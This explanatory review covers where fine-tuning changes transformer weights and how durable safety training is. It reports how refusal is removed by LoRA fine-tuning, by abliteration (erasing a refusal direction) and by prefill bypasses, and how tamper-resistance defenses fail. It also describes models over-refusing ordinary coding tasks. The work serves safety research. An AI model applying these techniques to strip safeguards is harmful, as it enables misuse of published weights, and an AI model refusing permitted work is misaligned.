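# Where fine-tuning changes a language model and how long the trained behavior lasts

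## What fine-tuning changes in a network, and three tests of durability

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to turn a pretrained language model, which continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Other methods confine the change to a few layers, one kind of module, or a small added update. Further training can also undo the effects of earlier training. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used a small added update to train Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat model from Meta, to stop refusing harmful requests. Experiments are needed to determine whether the location and size of a change affect how long the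 trained behavior lasts.

### Layers, modules and the residual stream

Current language models are typically transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

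Every layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions, and only forwards: a position can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The MLP module (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector that came in, and this running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the stream $x_i$ at position $i$ goes through layer $l$ in two steps:

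$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Because the modules add, whatever layer 5 writes is still there for layer 25 to read, unless some layer in between writes the opposite.

The MLP in most recent models has three weight matrices. This gated design has largely replaced older ones, as *Prox* (2026) notes. The up projection expands the vector, from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. The gate projection computes a second list of the same length, and the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry to scale each number up or down. The down projection reduces the result to 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. The down projection can be pictured as a store of 14,336 fixed vectors, with the up and gate projections determining how much of each to add. Attention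 has four more matrices, bringing the total to seven per layer. Query and key determine which positions to draw on, value determines what to take from them, and output writes the result into the stream. The MLP matrices are by far the largest of the seven, and in Llama 3 8B they hold about 5.6 of the 8 billion weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and runs again. The model uses the same weights at every position and in every run, and each new token depends on the answer so far, including its opening words.

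### The low-rank update

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, and it produces a complete second copy of the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The user chooses the constant $\alpha$, which controls the size of the update. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model at first behaves the same as before. After training, the user can add the product into $W$, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Anyone who kept $A$ and $B$ can subtract the product to recover the old weights.

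*Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the query and key matrices of Llama 2 7B as 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning may change all 16,777,216 weights in a matrix of this size. LoRA trains only 4,096 × r numbers in $B$ and as many in $A$, where r is the rank. At rank 16 this comes to 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent of the full count. At rank 1 it comes to 8,192, or one for every 2,048 original weights.

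Rank also has a geometric meaning. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and outputs the result along another direction. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the strengths are its singular values. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096, and a rank-one update has exactly one. In a two-dimensional example that ignores the scaling, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B$ is the column $(0, 2)$. For the input (3, 5), $A$ yields 3 and the update adds (0, 6). For the input (−1, 5), it adds (0, −2). The input changes the size and sign of what the update adds, but the addition is always along the second axis.

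A matrix may have many pieces but only a few strong ones. Researchers therefore also report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It equals 1 when only one piece has nonzero strength. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one set of behaviors twice, once with a rank-8 LoRA and once with an update of unlimited rank. The unlimited update ended with a median stable rank of 47, but the behaviors were learned no better than with the LoRA.

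### Why a small rank can have a large effect

Rank limits the number of directions in which an update can change a layer's output, but not the size of the change, which depends on $\alpha$ and on how large $A$ and $B$ grow in training. The update applies to every token of every input, and all later layers process the changed output.

Gröger and colleagues split what LoRA adds inside the network into a constant part, identical for every input, and a part that varies. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. They argue that the pretrained model can already do the task and that fine-tuning shifts it into a state in which it does. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The varying part alone kept 61 percent of the gain, so the two parts largely duplicate each other on these tasks. On arbitrary rules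 that pretraining cannot have taught, such as a made-up letter cipher, the constant part's share fell to 74 percent. Declining a request is presumably closer to the familiar tasks than to the cipher, since ordinary text contains many refusals.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which training just 13 numbers raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on grade-school math problems from 76 to 91 percent. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. When the model was instead trained to imitate worked solutions, adjusting the same 13 numbers raised its score to only 83 percent. It also matters which weights are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training randomly chosen weights moved them about as far as training carefully selected ones, but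 hardly changed the model's predictions. How much the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how much the behavior changes.

### Three senses of "where"

The claim that fine-tuning changed only a small part of a model can mean three things. Training may have changed only certain layers and modules, such as the down projection of layer 16. The update may have had low rank, meaning that it had few directions, wherever it was in the network. Or training may have changed the model's probabilities mainly at a few token positions in its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares a safety-trained model with its untrained counterpart at each successive token of an answer. If the two models' probabilities differ sharply for the first few tokens and hardly at all later, the alignment is shallow. This token depth is unrelated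 to layer depth, though people call both "deep".

These properties can vary independently. LoRA users choose the matrices and the rank separately, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, vary rank, module and layer one at a time. For example, a user could apply a rank-one update to all seven matrices in all 32 layers, or a full-rank update to a single matrix. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) restricted both rank and location, to one direction in one layer's down projection. This update performed about as well as a rank-32 update of every module in two of four settings and somewhat worse in the other two.

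Token depth, or how far into an answer the trained change reaches, depends on the training data and the objective, in particular on whether training ever rewards a change of course late in an answer. No choice of layer or rank in LoRA restricts an update to the start of the answer, because the same weights act at every token. For example, an update to a single direction in one layer can alter the three-hundredth token, while full fine-tuning can move every weight and still change only the opening words of the model's answers.

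The effect of fine-tuning may also appear in a different part of the network from the weights that changed. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices of attention, but found that 58.4 percent of the measured effect ran through the MLP modules, which transform what attention has written into the stream. In *Not How Many, But Which*, most of the trained weights were in the lower layers, while the predictions changed most in the later ones. An update can also act on one part of the text and affect another. When Gröger and colleagues switched a LoRA update on only while the model processed the question, it kept 83 percent of its gain, compared with 12 percent when they switched it on only for the answer.

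### Activation patching

To find out which layers a behavior depends on, researchers copy internal values, called activations, from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one module's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that module carries information about the landmark. They repeat this for every other module.

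The copying can go in two directions. Copying values from a run that shows the behavior into one that lacks it tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether the values being replaced are necessary for it. Real networks contain backups, where two modules can each produce the behavior on their own. Breaking only one of them leaves the behavior intact, so an experimenter who only tests for necessity would wrongly conclude that neither module matters.

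The variant of activation patching useful for studying fine-tuning keeps the input fixed and swaps the models. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model as both process the same prompt. If copying one layer's output makes the base model refuse, that output is sufficient for refusal. Training may not have changed that layer's weights, however, because its output also depends on the earlier layers, and a change in a much earlier layer may have caused the difference. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

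### Removal

A trained behavior can fail to last in three ways. The most direct is removal, in which further training or editing takes the behavior out of the weights. A model can lose its refusal behavior through harmful fine-tuning, which uses examples of compliance with harmful requests, or accidentally through benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary examples. Researchers usually measure the loss by comparing the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, before and after fine-tuning. The comparison is of little use without the amount of training involved, since enough training will presumably erase any behavior.

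Editing needs no training at all. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. If the harmful average were (1, 5) and the harmless one (1, 1), the difference would be (0, 4), which points along the second axis. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights they found one such refusal direction whose erasure suppressed refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction, scaled to length one, erasing it from a vector $x$ means

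$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

which in the toy case turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). The same subtraction works on the weights. Applied to every matrix that writes into the residual stream, it leaves a model that can no longer produce the direction. Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalization; the common name is now abliteration. It shows how far apart two senses of "where" can lie, since the edit has rank one in each matrix and yet touches every layer.

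Later work has qualified the single-direction account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for safety-related refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026) reviews experiments that separate a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbreak (a prompt or edit that defeats the refusals) can suppress the refusal signal while the network still represents the request as harmful.

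### Bypass

A bypass works around the trained weights without changing them. Changing weights or internal states requires direct access to them, whereas many attacks through the input also work on closed models, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out.

The simplest bypass is prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefilling began as a convenience, and earlier guidance from Anthropic recommended starting the answer with "{" so that the model would skip the pleasantries and produce structured data. A user can also write an opening that agrees to a harmful request, and if training changed only the model's opening words, little remains to stop it from complying. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that prefill the final answer. Providers cannot enforce this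 on open models that people run on their own machines.

The attack success rate measures bypass as the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer during the attack. A judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as harmful. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. Arditi and colleagues report 22.6 percent for an abliterated Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9 percent without it.

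Refusals and successful attacks need separate scores. Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". If an edit damages a model so badly that it answers everything with random words, the measured refusal rate drops to zero, although the model has become useless to an attacker. The search can also count an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it then supplies what the user asked for. Arditi and colleagues therefore kept a phrase-based refusal score separate from a safety score, for which a second model judged the content.

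### Wrong generalization

A trained behavior can generalize wrongly even when no one is attacking the model. Either it fails to appear where it should, as when a model refuses a request in English but grants it in another language, or it spreads to where it should not, as when training on one narrow task changes how the model behaves in general. Results on the training task cannot reveal this, so the test has to use material outside the training data: other languages and phrasings, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, unrelated questions, and standard benchmarks to check what the model has forgotten.

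Low-rank updates give a specific reason to run such tests. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had reached nearly the same accuracy on their training task. The LoRA models usually forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining than the fully fine-tuned ones, but with other choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate they forgot more, at almost identical task accuracy. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA also introduced strong singular directions unlike any in the original weight matrices. Weakening these directions after training restored much of what the models had forgotten, with very little loss on the task.

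## Removing refusal with low-rank adapters: Llama 2-Chat 70B and later tests

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2-Chat models in 2023. It had trained them to decline harmful requests by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Testers had also tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming. Meta's paper describes this work at length but does not discuss what someone with the weights could undo by further training. In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried to undo the safety training in the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, the largest of which was the most capable open model when it was released.

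### The 2023 experiment

Lermen and colleagues used LoRA with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Their synthetic examples paired harmful instructions with compliant answers. They quantized the frozen weights, which means storing them at a lower precision, in this case 8 bits each. At that precision a 70-billion-weight model needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory, and they trained it on a single GPU. Generating the data and renting the GPU cost less than $200 in total.

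Lermen and colleagues first measured refusal on AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. The original models refused nearly everything, while the fine-tuned 70B model refused 5 instructions, about 1 percent. But AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its instructions ask about bombs in slightly different words) and has little on large-scale risks such as biological weapons, so they wrote a second set, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories. Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of them, or 95 percent, and the fine-tuned version refused 5. For this count, a person also read every answer from the fine-tuned model and added refusals the phrase search had missed.

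RefusalBench has an eighth category of 103 requests about copyrighted material, which the training data did not cover. With these included, the fine-tuned model refused 1.9 percent of 886 questions, so it refused roughly a dozen of the copyright requests. The training apparently reduced refusal in general, not only for the kinds of request in its examples. The evidence is weak because many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless to begin with.

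A simple jailbreak prompt only partly bypassed refusal in the original Llama 2-Chat models, which still refused 35 to 55 percent of AdvBench requests. With the same prompt, the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

The fine-tuning hardly changed the model's performance on tests of general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the 70B model's score rose from 62 to 63 percent. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, it rose from 82 to 83 percent. Lermen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Mixtral, an open model with a different architecture, and both scores fell by less than one point.

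These results showed that a low-rank update can remove refusal from a large, heavily safety-trained model at a price an individual can afford. The study did not include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, so it left open whether the low rank of the update mattered. The tests counted refusals but did not grade how useful the harmful answers were. Lermen and colleagues withheld the fine-tuned weights, the dataset and the exact method to limit misuse, so other researchers can check the general finding but cannot repeat the same run.

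They proposed a modest goal for future defenses, which is to guarantee that a model withstands LoRA up to a certain rank. The usefulness of such a guarantee would depend on how much an attacker gains by using a higher rank or training all the weights.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA disturbed earlier safety training more than full fine-tuning did, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. They studied LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA is made by training Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on images and text so that it can use the output of a visual encoder. They compared fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions of LLaVA at two sizes, all trained on the same data.

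Zong and colleagues gave these models harmful requests in text alone so that they could compare the results with Vicuna's. They used AdvBench in two forms, unchanged and with an added instruction to begin the answer by agreeing. They also used the 200 unsafe questions from XSTest, which also includes harmless questions that sound unsafe. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

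The training data was meant to be ordinary, but much of it came from other language models. A safety classifier flagged 247 of the examples as unsafe, fewer than one in 2,000. Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained all four models. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model and test | Vicuna | Full, all data | LoRA, all data | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
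| 7B, AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 7B, AdvBench with added instruction | 69.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B, AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 13B, AdvBench with added instruction | 49.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With all the data, LoRA reduced safety more than full fine-tuning did in every row, by 2 to 8.5 points. With the cleaned data, the LoRA models were slightly safer in three of the six rows. A clear gap remained only for the 13B model on XSTest, where the rates were 10.5 and 6.5 percent (21 and 13 questions).

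Zong and colleagues think LoRA learns more effectively from a small amount of data, so it picks up a few hundred harmful examples that full fine-tuning mostly fails to learn. The cleaned runs fit that explanation, but they don't rule out a simpler one, that the LoRA runs just trained harder. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the learning rate and the constant α affect how much LoRA forgets, and Zong and colleagues had only one LoRA model and one fully fine-tuned model per size and dataset. On this evidence, low rank offers no protection, but it is too early to say that low rank itself causes the damage.

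In the same study, LoRA restored refusal about as well as it had removed it. Zong and colleagues trained the finished LLaVA models further on about 3,000 safety examples, mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones so that the models would not start refusing everything. On AdvBench with the added instruction, full fine-tuning cut the 7B model's attack success rate from 78 to 13 percent, and LoRA cut it to 12 percent. Full fine-tuning did somewhat better on the 13B model, reaching 6 percent compared with 10 percent for LoRA.

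### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Comparisons between single runs are unreliable because an attack that fails with one learning rate may succeed with another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for effective attack settings, as a determined attacker would. They tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These included base models, chat models and several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

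Each model went through nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. A third used the same examples translated into French. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak prompt. Two more used harmless text, again one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. The ninth optimized the vectors that the model receives as input, without changing its weights.

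For each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded every trial that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10 percent, and kept the most harmful of the rest. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a compliant but useless answer scores low.

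After tampering, every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Not all of this harmfulness is due to the attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reached 0.90, had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

Averaged over the models, harmful full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and harmful LoRA 0.81. Both used 1,350 examples and benefited from the search. The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which Hossain and colleagues carried out with LoRA. It averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. The French-language attack, which used full fine-tuning, averaged 0.76. An attacker therefore loses almost no effectiveness by training a low-rank update instead of the full model.

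This comparison is about rank, not location. The adapters were applied to all the attention and MLP matrices, with ranks from 8 to 64. An update confined to one layer or a single direction might do less.

The near-tie also helps explain the gap that Zong and colleagues observed. Harmful examples made up a tiny fraction of their data, which nobody had chosen to make the model unsafe. With such data, how quickly a method learns a rare pattern can matter. Once an attacker supplies a full set of harmful examples and tunes the settings, both methods can probably remove refusal to the same extent.

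Larger models reached higher scores after harmful LoRA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.83 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.81. In a smaller follow-up with 30 trials each, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is the same size as Llama 2-Chat 70B and was no harder to tamper with than its predecessor had been two and a half years earlier.

The cap on lost capability is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. At an accuracy near 45 percent, that gives a standard error of about four points. Some models that lost more capability than the cap allows will have passed by chance, and some that lost less will have been excluded. The error is too small to explain such high worst-case scores in every model.

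### The defended models

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot control later fine-tuning, so any protection must be built in before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, such as simulating attacks during training. The defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the benchmark mostly failed. One trained with a method called CRL had a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended original (lower is better). After harmless fine-tuning, it did better than the original, averaging 0.26 against 0.35.

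TAR, a defense designed against harmful fine-tuning, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Part of the drop occurred because the model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. Accepting such answers raised its score to only 24 percent.

How well TAR seems to work also depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues graded the answers again with a smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores. On this measure, the TAR model averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks and the original model averaged 0.76, a much larger difference than with the first judge. The CRL model averaged 0.70, so changing the judge made little difference to how well CRL seems to work.

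Because published defended models might be poor examples of their methods, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. None of the defenses withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy below 10 percent, and attackers could still raise average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

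Some of the defenses were built for weaker attacks and can help against them. Hossain and colleagues tried a LoRA attack with little training and only 2 percent harmful data. With settings tuned to that attack, a defense called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score on the base version of Llama-3-8B was still 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, no setting of the two defenses they tuned kept the score below 0.82. A defense of this kind increases the training an attacker needs, but the attacker can do the extra training.

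Slowing an attack can still be useful, but a test that measures the model only before and after the attack will miss the delay. *TamperTest*, another benchmark for open models, measures safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral. It also exposed failures in existing defenses.

### Why so small an update is enough

The usual explanation is that refusal suppresses abilities without erasing them. The model learned the knowledge behind a harmful answer in pretraining, so an update only has to make it answer instead of refusing. A change along a few directions can do that, just as Arditi and colleagues could suppress refusal by erasing a single direction.

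The small amount of training data supports this explanation. The follow-up harmful LoRA attacks on the two larger models used just 64 examples, too few to teach a model the subject matter of the many different requests in StrongREJECT. Yet Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered those requests in enough detail to score 0.93. The unchanged MMLU and HellaSwag results from 2023 also support the explanation, because they show that removing refusal left the model's other abilities intact.

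Base models provide another check because they have not had a chat model's safety training. If refusal only suppresses what a model learned in pretraining, a chat model without its refusals should be about as harmful as its base model after the same attack. This was true of the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, though the chat versions scored slightly higher. Both versions refused at similar rates after tampering, and the chat versions seem to have scored higher because they gave better answers.

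The Qwen3 models fit less well. After tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other sizes showed the same pattern. In the worst case, the difference shrank to 0.85 against 0.89. The chat versions still refused more often, and their answers to harmful requests were lower in quality. Evidently, either some of what their later training added was harder to remove than a simple switch, or it had weakened the underlying ability.

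The explanation also implies that a small update could not draw out dangerous material the model never learned, so an attacker would have to teach it from scratch. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that rely on refusal, so their results do not apply to models whose developers kept such material out of the training data.

### Compliance and useful capability

A model that no longer refuses may still give answers that are vague, wrong or already easy to find, so Hossain and colleagues limited how much capability a model could lose. When they let the search maximize harmfulness without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent (guessing among the ten options yields about 10 percent). The model still received a high harmfulness score, although it would have been of little use to anyone.

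The cap removes only the worst of these cases. MMLU-Pro covers subjects such as biology, engineering and philosophy, and a model can keep its score without being able to guide someone through a dangerous procedure. StrongREJECT's grader scores answers on whether they read as specific and convincing, so fluent instructions that would fail in practice can pass. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in the harmfulness score and in MMLU-Pro accuracy were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of −0.39, so neither measure can replace the other.

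The objection concerns how much harm a given model could do and does not dispute how easily refusal can be removed. It also weakens as models improve, because a more capable model can do more harm once it stops refusing. Lermen and colleagues themselves thought the models of their time had limited potential for misuse. They worried about later models with stronger skills in areas such as hacking and biology, since a developer cannot take back published weights.

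## Adding refusal to reasoning models with a rank-one adapter

A low-rank update can add refusal as well as remove it. Zong and colleagues had already used one to restore refusal in their image-reading models, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed that a rank of one can be enough for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its existing refusals, so developers add safety training afterwards, but this can damage the reasoning.

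### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They measured it on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained all its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, using two datasets in separate runs. Each answer in DirectRefusal is a short fixed thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal, while the answers in SafeChain include long chains of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three math and science benchmarks, and the share of 1,000 harmful test requests that got a harmful answer.

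| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower than Qwen-32B-Instruct had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points but left about half of the harmful answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training.

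Some of the tax is probably over-refusal rather than lost ability. Benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a low score does not show how much reasoning ability the model has lost. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that a fully fine-tuned model often refused ordinary programming tasks. A standard coding test hid this by supplying the first words of each answer, which effectively forced the model to write code, so they removed those words from the test.

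### One direction instead of dozens

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal to train three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models (7, 8 and 14 billion weights) that learned to reason from its answers. They trained each model once with full fine-tuning for five passes over the data and once with LoRA for ten. The standard LoRA run used rank one and changed only the MLP modules. They measured safety as the share of the 310 StrongREJECT requests that got a safe answer, as judged by a safety classifier. They tested reasoning with a math competition (AIME 2024), a set of hard science questions (GPQA) and two programming benchmarks.

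Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but much worse at reasoning. The rank-one update made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model did slightly worse on programming and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests.

In the 14B model, the full fine-tuning updates to most weight matrices had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100, which means each of these updates had at least about 40 directions. A single direction per matrix was enough to teach refusal, so most of these directions were unnecessary for it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the extra changes interfered with the weights that reasoning depends on. However, their experiment does not fully separate the effect of rank from that of training intensity, because they used the same learning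 rate for both methods. A gentler full fine-tuning run might have harmed reasoning less.

### Rank, module and layer

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the update on the 14B model, which has 48 layers. They saved the model after every pass and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning from each setting.

Higher ranks brought no benefit. Rank one gave the best results on AIME and was at or near the best on GPQA. The strength of the update may also have differed between ranks, because LoRA multiplies its update by α/r and the only listed value of α is 16. With α = 16, the multiplier is 16 for rank one and 4 for rank four.

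Training attention along with the MLP modules made little difference. The experiments did not include training attention alone, so they show that training attention is unnecessary here, but not whether it would be enough by itself. Within the MLP, updating only the up projection worked about as well as updating all three matrices, and better on the two programming benchmarks. Updating only the gate or down projection worked less well.

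They leave the reason open, but the structure of the MLP suggests one. Let $g(x)$ be the gate values for input $x$, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. A rank-one update $ba^{\top}$ to the up projection then adds the following to the residual stream:

$$(a^{\top}x)\; W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(g(x)\odot b\big)$$

A rank-one update to the up projection can add vectors in different directions for different inputs, because the gate values change with the input. A rank-one update to the down projection can only add one fixed vector in varying amounts. This difference may explain the up projection's advantage.

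To test which layers matter, the researchers trained only the up projections, in 16 layers at a time. Training layers 17 to 32 worked best, matching an update to all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and falling slightly short on programming. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 were clearly worse. The middle range shares all but layers 21 to 24 with the other two, so the test does not locate the important layers precisely. It also shows only where new refusal is easiest to add, which may differ from where a chat model's existing refusal is located.

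The smallest successful update had very few trainable parameters. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a rank-one update to one up projection has 18,432 parameters, so updating 16 layers would take about 295,000, or less than 0.004 percent of the number of weights in the model.

### A linear model of forgetting

To explain why low rank protects reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze a linear regression with two tasks. The base task stands for reasoning and the new task for refusal. Each task depends on its own set of input directions, and the two sets are perpendicular. Training starts from the solution to the base task but uses data only from the new task.

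The new data contains faint noise along the directions that matter for the base task. This noise is unrelated to the correct output, so full fine-tuning eventually shrinks the weights along those directions to zero, which erases the base task. A low-rank update can change only a few directions. Under the model's assumptions, fitting the new task reduces the training error most, so the update uses its directions for that first. It uses any remaining directions to erase the base task, starting with its strongest parts.

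Suppose the new task needs $r_{\mathrm{ft}}$ directions and the update has rank $r$, which is at least as large. The surplus is $\Delta = r - r_{\mathrm{ft}}$, and the loss on the base task is, up to a negligible term, at most

$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{intdim}(\Theta_{\mathrm{base}})}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and the denominator is the stable rank of the base solution. If that stable rank is 100 and the new task needs one direction, a rank-one update adds almost nothing to the loss on the base task, and a rank-five update adds at most about 4 percent of $C$. If the stable rank is only 4, the bound for a rank-five update is $C$ itself, so the model could lose the base task entirely. An update with too few directions cannot fit the new task.

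The theory therefore predicts that rank-one safety training works when refusal is simple and the ability it must preserve is complex. No one has measured the stable rank of "reasoning" in this sense, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman say only that it is plausibly high. They tested the prediction by giving refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and checking how well it still handled simpler language tasks. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off. This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one model, which is much smaller than the others and was tested on different benchmarks.

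### Safety as a separate adapter

Larger chat models do not show the same limit. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on a mixture that added 12,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and accuracy on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500, all as percentages.

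| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
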